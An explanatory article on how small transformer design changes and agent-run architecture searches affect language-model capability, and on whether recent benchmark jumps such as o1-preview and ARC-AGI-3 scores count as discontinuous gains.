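# Small architecture changes and automated search as sources of sudden capability gains in language models

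## Transformer layers, training and automated search

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers improve these models partly by training larger networks on more text with more computing hardware, and partly by changing the design, sometimes by changing a single formula inside the network. People used to work out such design changes by hand, but programs now propose and test some of them. In the newest systems, the program that proposes the changes is itself a language model.

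### One token through one layer

Most current language models are variants of the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts (also called parameters). To process the sentence "The trophy does not fit in the case because it is too big" correctly, a transformer has to connect the token "it" to the trophy rather than the case.

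The model first replaces "it" with a vector, a list of d numbers; d, the width of the model, was 512 in the original design. Inside the layer, attention comes first. Three weight matrices turn the vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Every other token in the sentence has its own query, key and value. The dot product of the query for "it" with the key of each token gives one score per token, and a function named softmax converts those scores into positive shares that add up to one. The output for "it" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. If "trophy" gets a large share, the vector for "it" now carries information about the trophy. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

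softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of each query and key. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax to a point where the training signal almost vanishes. A model that predicts the next token must also not use later tokens, so the layer sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations side by side ("heads"), each 64 numbers wide, and used a fourth matrix to merge the results.

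The feed-forward network comes next and processes each token separately. One matrix, W₁, expands the token's vector x from d numbers to 4d, an activation function changes the expanded numbers, and a second matrix, W₂, shrinks the result back to d. The original activation function was ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without bias terms, the network computes max(0, xW₁)W₂.

The layer adds the output of attention, and then of the feed-forward network, to that part's input (the residual connection), so each part adjusts the vector instead of replacing it. A normalization step keeps the numbers in a steady range. The original design normalized after each addition, but by the time Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) compared dozens of variants in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implementers were normalizing before each part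 instead, because training works better that way. After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax turn the vector into probabilities for the next token.

### How much of a layer a small change touches

The figures below are weight counts for a standard layer with an example width of 2,048, based on the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

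| Part of the layer | Matrices | Weights | At d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Four of size d × d | 4d² | 16.8 million |
| Feed-forward network | One d × 4d, one 4d × d | 8d² | 33.6 million |
| Whole layer | Six | 12d² | 50.3 million |

Current layers differ slightly from the original design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) uses a typical recent design as its baseline. The baseline has 24 layers of width d = 2,048, in which groups of heads share keys and values and the feed-forward network has three matrices instead of the original two. Each layer has about 2.5d² weights in attention and 8.25d² in the feed-forward network, or 45 million in total, and the full stack has a little over a billion.

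Replacing ReLU with another simple activation function leaves every weight matrix in a transformer layer the same size. It changes only the formula applied between two of them, often with one line of code. But that formula runs for every token in every layer, so the number of weights a change alters is a poor guide to its effect.

### Loss, benchmark scores and training compute

In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability. A loss of 1.68 means that the model assigns the correct token a probability of about 19 percent, as a geometric mean. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which is impossible because text is not fully predictable.

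A benchmark score is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions, which is closer to a measure of usefulness than loss is. Zhao and colleagues average the scores from twelve such tests, and their baseline gets about 48 percent. Lower loss usually comes with higher benchmark scores, but the relationship is loose. Across the variants that Narang and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 on a set of language-understanding tasks and only 0.69 on a question-answering task that depends on stored knowledge. A large change in one measure can also come with a small change in the other. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax in attention with a function that scores each token independently, loss rose by just 2.4 percent, but the benchmark average fell by 16 points.

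Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D training tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model computes its prediction, and calculating the adjustments to the weights takes about four more operations. The approximation ignores the comparison of tokens in attention, which adds little compute for wide models on short texts but more on long texts. Researchers also differ on what N covers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the tables that translate between tokens and vectors, while later work included them.

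*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same formula, the smaller baseline of Zhao and colleagues, with 1.2 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, took about 3,500 times less compute. Most controlled comparisons of layer designs are done near this smaller scale, where a research group has enough compute to train twenty models.

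A scaling law describes how loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor and α sets how fast the loss approaches it, and treats the law as a local fit to experiments, since the slope can differ between settings. Hoffmann and colleagues split the reducible part in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

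E is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training. Using this fit and two other methods, based on more than 400 training runs, they concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and beat it by over seven points on a broad knowledge test without any new kind of layer. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, though developers now often go far beyond it to get a small model that needs less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

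The exponents are small, so a small difference in loss can be worth a lot of compute. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4 percent and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. They also found that a model's shape hardly matters at a fixed parameter count, since a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On their curve, however, a 3 percent difference in loss corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute. How much a design change seems to matter therefore depends on whether it is measured in loss or in compute, which is one reason researchers convert design gains into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new one.

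### A person changes one formula

The usual test of a design change is an ablation: train the model with and without the change, keep everything else fixed, and compare. Shazeer (2020), an author of the original transformer paper, did this for the feed-forward network in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. One of his candidates, SwiGLU, computes

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where Swish(z) is z multiplied by a smooth switch between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors number by number. One branch thus acts as a gate on the other. The design needs three matrices, so Shazeer cut the inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to hold parameters and computation constant. Otherwise any gain might have come from extra weights.

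Shazeer trained each variant to fill in missing stretches of text. After 524,288 training steps, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU, a gap of 0.041. To measure seed noise, the spread between runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, he also did four shorter runs per variant, of 65,536 steps each. ReLU averaged 1.997 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and SwiGLU averaged 1.944 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the difference is much larger than the noise.

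A lead in the short runs did not always last. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, was ahead of ReLU by 0.014 at that stage, nearly three standard deviations, but the lead was gone by the end of the full run (1.679 against 1.677).

Narang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with five short runs per variant. Their ReLU baseline reached 2.182 ± 0.005, GELU 2.179 and SwiGLU 2.127. Again, GELU's difference from the baseline was within the noise, while SwiGLU improved on the baseline by about eleven standard deviations. The replication is not fully independent, since Shazeer was a co-author and both studies used the same T5 setup. SwiGLU's adoption in other models is better evidence that the gain holds elsewhere. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

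Shazeer did not explain why the gated versions work, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. So the best-known improvement of this kind came from trying seven alternatives to ReLU and keeping the ones that scored well, which a program can also do.

### A program runs the trials

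In automated search, a program proposes a variant, trains a small version of it, scores the result and uses the score to decide what to try next. It can repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The method depends on each trial being cheap, because nobody could afford a thousand full-size training runs.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes one such loop in detail. A language-model agent inspects the current design and the earlier results, makes one change to the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss on text held back from training. The agent keeps the change if the loss improves and otherwise restores the old code. One run covers about 100 experiments. In a control, the same agent can adjust settings such as the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) but cannot change the architecture. Without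 such a control, an improvement from better settings can be mistaken for the discovery of a better layer.

The best-known example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that he let an agent work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. If the 20 contributed equally, each sped up training by about half a percent. That is useful for two days of unattended work, but it looks much more like tuning than a breakthrough. However, a single small search is weak evidence about what larger ones might find.

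Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the choice of data, settings and architecture. He replied that the earlier architecture searches were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its previous experiments and has internet access. Both kinds of search share a weakness with Shazeer's short runs. They select variants by their results in small or brief trials, and a variant that leads in those trials, as GELU did, may lose that lead in the full training run.

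### Steady progress or a jump

A change of architecture has produced a large gain at least once. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained beat the best earlier single model with about a sixth of that model's training compute. But the transformer was a larger change than SwiGLU, which is a new formula within an existing architecture. The transformer replaced the recurrent networks that then dominated the field, which process text one position after another.

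It is an open question whether small changes, found by people or by programs, can ever cause a similar step, meaning a jump that delivers at once the progress that would have taken much longer on the earlier trend. A step could come from a single edit with an unusually large effect, or from many modest edits found by a search and released together. A search that only finds modest edits faster than people did would make the trend steeper without causing a jump.

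Karpathy's experiment drew much of its attention because of the possibility that an AI system could improve its own code and training. Such a system might then be better at finding the next improvement, and some researchers fear that this cycle would accelerate into what they call an intelligence explosion. Kahn notes that Karpathy's agent improved a different and much smaller model rather than itself, and was no better at research when it finished than when it began.

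## What counts as a discontinuous gain

A discontinuous gain requires a clear departure from the earlier trend in capability. A new model can break a record, surprise its users or put its developer ahead of every rival without departing from that trend. To decide whether a new layer or an automated search has produced a discontinuous gain, researchers need a measure of capability, a record of how fast that measure was rising before, and a rule for how large a departure counts.

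### Years of progress delivered at once

The research group AI Impacts worked out such a rule for a survey of abrupt advances in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump in years. Suppose that a measure stood at y₀ at time t₀ and had been rising by r units a year, and that a new development takes it to y₁ at time t₁. The size of the jump is then

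D = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

The first term converts the gain into years of progress at the old pace, and the second subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, so D is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it is further ahead than that. It calls a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point. Across 38 trends, from bridge spans to superconductors, the group found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend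 in explosive power per unit of weight. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. The researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so such jumps are probably less common in technology at large.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) included two AI trends in its survey, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. The rating of the best chess program rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Programs overtook the best human players during that period, so a technology can pass a famous milestone without a sudden jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was just two years old.

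Calculating r requires a judgment about the shape of the old trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier data better.

A change of slope raises r from some date on, and no single result has to stand out. However, Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. When physicists found a new kind of superconductor in 1987, the record temperature jumped by 140 years' worth of progress, then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Nobody could have known on the day of the discovery whether the faster pace would last.

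One developer's lead is also different from a discontinuous gain, because it compares companies at one date and doesn't measure the trend. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-4 held the top place on a broad index of AI capability for about a year, and since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company can hold a long lead because its rivals are slow, and a discontinuous gain can give its inventor almost no lead if others copy it within months.

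AI Impacts' thresholds suit technologies such as bridges better than language models. The transformer is only nine years old, and a jump worth even one year of progress would matter a great deal. A workable definition of a step is a result whose D exceeds one year by more than the measurement error. The one-year threshold is a convention, and the value of D is more informative than whether it passes that threshold.

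### How a test can create a jump

Suppose a question has a ten-part answer, such as a ten-digit number, and the grader gives credit only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each part | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 85% | 19.7% |
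| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

As accuracy on each part of an answer rises steadily from 80 to 95 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11 to 60 percent. If a developer releases one model at the start of that range and the next at the end, the test score jumps between releases, although accuracy on each part improved by less than a fifth.

This effect was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, on short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that all-or-nothing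 grading might hide gradual improvement.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. When they graded arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sharp rise became a smooth curve. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

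Later work partly supports each side. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used metrics that give partial credit, so the choice of metric cannot explain every case. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that some of these thresholds are predictable. Briefly training a small model on the task itself makes the improvement appear in weaker models. By measuring how far this shifted the threshold, they could predict in some cases whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

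A threshold can also be real in the sense that it matters to users. Grace gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Planes had been getting faster for years, but none counted toward the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The record then reflected years of gradual gains in speed all at once. Similarly, someone who needs all ten parts of an answer to be right gets little from a model that gets each part right 80 percent of the time, and a lot from one that does so 95 percent of the time.

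A modest improvement to a layer could push a model past a threshold where its test score rises sharply, but a little more training compute would have done the same. To judge how much the layer contributed, researchers need to know how much compute it replaced.

### Converting a gain into compute

The compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement as the ratio g = C_old / C_new of the compute that the old and new methods need for the same result. On the curve by Kaplan and colleagues, loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, so a new layer that lowers the loss by 2 percent at the same compute has a gain of (1/0.98)²⁰ ≈ 1.5.

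Turning g into years requires a rate of progress. An essay in a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a guess that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. At ten times a year, a gain of 1.5 is worth about nine weeks of progress, and at two times a year, seven months. To deliver a full year of progress at once, a single design change would need a gain of about 10, or about 2 at the slowest rate in that range. The essay calls the evidence behind such estimates shoddy, so these figures are only a rough guide to how large a discontinuous gain must be.

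The calculation also assumes that g is the same at every scale, which is true only if the old and new methods improve equally fast with compute. Let the old method's loss be a·C^(−α) and the new one's b·C^(−β). Setting the old loss at compute gC equal to the new loss at C gives

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the power of C disappears and the gain is constant. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute, which makes the change scale-dependent. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's gain over an older recurrent network grew from 6.3 to 26 times as training compute rose thirtyfold. Such an invention can look minor in its first small experiments and become important only as developers train larger models. It is more likely to appear as a change of slope than as a step on a chart of capability over time.

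Compute-equivalent gain is harder to apply to recent models because developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on training after pretraining. That figure is missing for both of the best-known candidates for a recent discontinuous gain, so the evidence on them comes from test scores.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

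GPT-4 scored 126.2 on this index in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 was the record 15 months later. That is 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3 points a year. Twelve weeks after that, o1-preview scored 135.8, a gain of 5.8 points. At the earlier pace this was 1.9 years of progress, and subtracting the twelve weeks gives a D of 1.7 years, which passes the one-year line. (The smaller o1-mini, released on the same day, scored slightly higher still.)

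But the estimate of the earlier pace is based on only two models, and other estimates differ. Epoch AI puts progress among models without reasoning at 6 points a year, though that figure includes some later releases. A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data starting in 2021, puts progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year.

| Earlier pace | Points a year | Gain in years of progress | D, after subtracting 12 weeks |
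|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| All records before April 2024 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The scores are uncertain too. The 90 percent interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so D could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.9 years even at the slowest of the three paces. The interval for GPT-4 is wider. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page, which uses another edition of the index, lists the model at 134, which reduces the gain to four points.

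The gain was also uneven. On that page, o1-preview scores 82 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On problems in the style of a mathematics olympiad qualifier, it scores 31 percent, compared with Claude's 7. But on graduate-level science questions it scores 50 percent, slightly below Claude's 54. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without this kind of reasoning came within 1.5 points of o1-preview on the index only six weeks later.

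The evidence that progress became faster around the release of o1-preview is fairly strong, while the evidence that the model itself was a step is borderline. Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year, in close to a straight line. The exact date of the change in slope is less clear. Epoch AI puts the best-fitting break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

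OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding chains of reasoning that work. It reports that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason before each answer. It mentions no new layer or automated search, but OpenAI has not published the model's design, so an undisclosed architecture change is possible.

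A second developer's models make that explanation unnecessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3, without changing the architecture, and then trained it mainly by reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7, and their 90 percent intervals do not overlap. The gain of 6.6 points is about as large as o1-preview's. R1 also overtook OpenAI's o1-preview only four months after o1-preview was released, so o1-preview's gain did not keep it ahead for long.

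The idea also developed gradually. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) traces it to chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022 in which users got better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. OpenAI later made the technique part of the model's training.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

The other candidate is a jump in scores on the benchmark that *ARC-AGI-3* introduces. A model plays simple games on a grid of colored cells without being told the rules or the goal, and must work out both by trial and error. People can solve all the games with no preparation. The best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same kind of test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this "a noticeable step-function change", though ARC Prize does not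 claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

The scoring exaggerates differences between models, much as exact-match grading does. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and the test stops it at five times as many. Levels come in sequence, a failed level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that finishes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the person, scores 5 percent for the game. A model that finishes all five with 25 percent more actions than the person scores 64 percent.

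Even a gain's starting point depends on the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25 percent for Opus 4.6 at launch, when the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. The foundation later published a lower baseline, close to the median player, and a score of 0.50 percent.

Several models appeared between March and September. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists the scores up to early July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds Claude Opus 5 from later that month. The table shows their scores and their ranks on the broader Capabilities Index.

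| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |

Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record but scored only half a point more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, well within the error, so its gain was not a general jump in capability. The order in which the foundation tested the models also made the record look more abrupt. Anthropic's Fable-class models, the first of which came out in June, score around 20 percent, so the actual rise from 1.5 to 30 percent was less steep than in the official record.

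Astra's D depends on the scale. The record rose by about 30 percentage points from late March to late July, and Astra added 32.5 points in the next six weeks, which put it about three months ahead of a straight line. But percentage scores flatten near 0 and 100, so log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, may be a fairer scale. In log-odds, the record rose from −5.3 to −0.8 in the first four months and then to 0.5 with Astra. That last gain took about six weeks and would have taken five to six at the earlier pace, so D is close to zero. In July, Alberto extended the line on the chart and concluded that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year.

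Astra does not come near the one-year line on either scale. The trend is also less than half a year old and starts almost at zero, where any first success looks enormous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes jumps of that kind when it estimates how common discontinuities are. Overall, the record is better described as very fast progress on one narrow kind of task.

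Another source of apparent jumps is the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can keep from earlier turns. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping that reasoning, and summarizing old moves instead of deleting them, raised the model's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier than the official ones. This 25-point gain, made without changing the model, was larger than the one Opus 5 had added to the official record.

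François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that such settings are fair if they are general-purpose and open to all users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. With the harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scores 99.9 percent, and it still scores 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to none. With the standard harness and maximum effort, it scores 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the figures came from different harnesses.

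Astra's 62.7 percent is still a real improvement over earlier models in the same setup, but little is publicly known about its cause. OpenAI credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects. The Decoder considers it plausible that Anthropic trained Opus 5 for similar puzzles, because the company finished the model after the benchmark's format became public. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Neither company has attributed its gain to a new layer or to a design found by automated search.

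## How much a single change to a layer adds

Developers of flagship models rarely reveal what caused a gain, so the best evidence on single changes to a layer comes from ablations of smaller models. Two large comparisons of this kind, published five years apart, cover about 70 transformer variants. Most made no measurable difference or did worse than the standard design. The variants that helped produced gains that a moderately larger training run would also have produced.

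### Gates in the feed-forward network

SwiGLU is one form of the gated linear unit (GLU), in which one expanded copy of the token's vector acts as a gate on another:

(σ(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Each variant is named after its activation function σ. With a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the unit is the original GLU. GELU gives GeGLU, Swish gives SwiGLU and ReLU gives ReGLU. If xV is 3 at some position, a gate value of 0.1 produces an output of 0.3, and a gate value of 0.9 produces 2.7. Both factors depend on the token, so the unit can multiply two features of the token, which a plain ReLU can't do in one step.

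Narang and colleagues also trained a version of the layer with no activation function, which just multiplies xW by xV. Its final loss was 1.798, compared with 1.838 for ReLU and 1.789 for SwiGLU. The multiplication alone accounts for about four fifths of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU, so the gate's exact activation function matters little.

SwiGLU's loss is 2.7 percent lower than ReLU's. On the curve by Kaplan and colleagues, a reduction of that size takes about 1.7 times the training compute. The conversion is rough because that curve describes next-token prediction, while these models learned to fill in missing stretches of text. If methods improve tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's central guess, a factor of 1.7 is about twelve weeks of progress.

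Squared ReLU is an even simpler formula, which an automated search found:

(max(0, xW₁))² W₂

Squared ReLU has no separate gate, but it keeps the multiplication. Since max(0, z)² equals z · max(0, z), it is the same as ReGLU with one matrix used as both W and V. This removes a third of the weights, so a designer can make the network 50% wider and keep the original number of weights.

### Changes inside attention

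Query-key normalization (QK-Norm) rescales each query and key before the model takes their dot product. For a query q, it computes

q̂ = g ⊗ q / √(mean of q²)

where g is a set of learned factors that start at one. A normalized vector of dₖ numbers has length √dₖ, so at the start of training no attention score can exceed √dₖ, which is 8 for a head 64 numbers wide. Without the normalization, scores can keep growing until softmax gives nearly everything to one token and the training signal fades.

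Softmax causes another problem because the attention shares it assigns always add up to one. A head that finds nothing relevant in the text must still assign its attention somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 46.7 percent of attention in a 15-billion-parameter model went to the first token.

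Their remedy is a gate on the output of each attention head:

Y′ = Y ⊗ sigmoid(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the layer's input and W is a new weight matrix. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing for that token. With the gate, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8 percent. The average gate value was 0.12, so the gates were mostly closed.

Qiu and colleagues give a second reason why the gate works. In a standard layer, there is nothing nonlinear between the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that merges the heads, so for each head they act as one matrix of limited rank. A gate between them removes this limit. Tests of several variants support this explanation, using perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). The standard model had a perplexity of 6.03 and the gated one 5.76. A gate placed after the merging matrix, where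 it doesn't separate the two, gave 6.02. A simple normalization between the matrices, which adds almost no weights, gave 5.85. Shutting heads off also matters, since a gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 only lowered perplexity to 5.90.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, change softmax itself. For attention scores x₁ to x_N, the share of token i becomes

max(0, e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

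For three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −1, softmax gives shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softpick gives 0.91, 0 and 0, leaving the remaining 0.09 unassigned. If every score is negative, every share is zero and the head outputs zero. Softpick uses absolute values in the denominator so that tokens with negative scores still affect the result. When the researchers left those tokens out of the denominator, the model did worse over longer training, probably because heads that output zero had no way to become active again.

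Softpick removed attention sinks completely, but the larger model performed worse with it than with softmax. At 340 million parameters, its loss was within 0.004 of softmax's and its benchmark scores were about equal. At 1.8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.5 to 6 points lower. At the end of training, 21 percent of the heads in the larger model produced almost nothing, compared with 9 percent in the smaller one. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that these dead heads are one cause of the larger model's worse results.

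### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of improvements to the transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. To find out why, Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of the changes in a single codebase. They trained 51 variants of a model with 223 million parameters, each on about 34 billion tokens and nearly all with the same settings.

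Fifteen of the 51 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and ten beat it by more than 0.015. Five of those ten were gated feed-forward units. Another was RMS normalization, a simplified way of keeping vectors in a steady range, which also made training 5 percent faster. The other four used more parameters, more time or both. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had the lowest loss, 1.758. It has many feed-forward networks but sends each token through only one, so it did about as much computation as the baseline with five times the parameters. By the same rough conversion, its improvement in loss is equivalent to about 2.4 times the compute, but the Switch Transformer is a much larger change than a new formula.

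Bugs could explain why so many published improvements failed, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct. To test whether poorly chosen settings were the cause, the researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. The researchers concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code and tasks their inventors used. As evidence, they note that several of the successful designs came from the same codebase as their own experiments.

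### Nineteen changes under one recipe

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a similar comparison with mostly newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 changes, three of which are combinations (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). Every model in the main comparison has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer and learning rate. Computation per training step differs by at most 0.13 percent. The baseline already includes SwiGLU and RMS normalization, both successful earlier changes, so a new change has to improve on a design that already benefits from them.

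The main measure is average accuracy on twelve benchmarks, which cover common sense, reading, science and general knowledge. Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. Their standard deviation, 0.21 points, is the estimate of seed noise. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, and in another that the order stayed fixed. If the order was fixed, 0.21 probably understates the noise.

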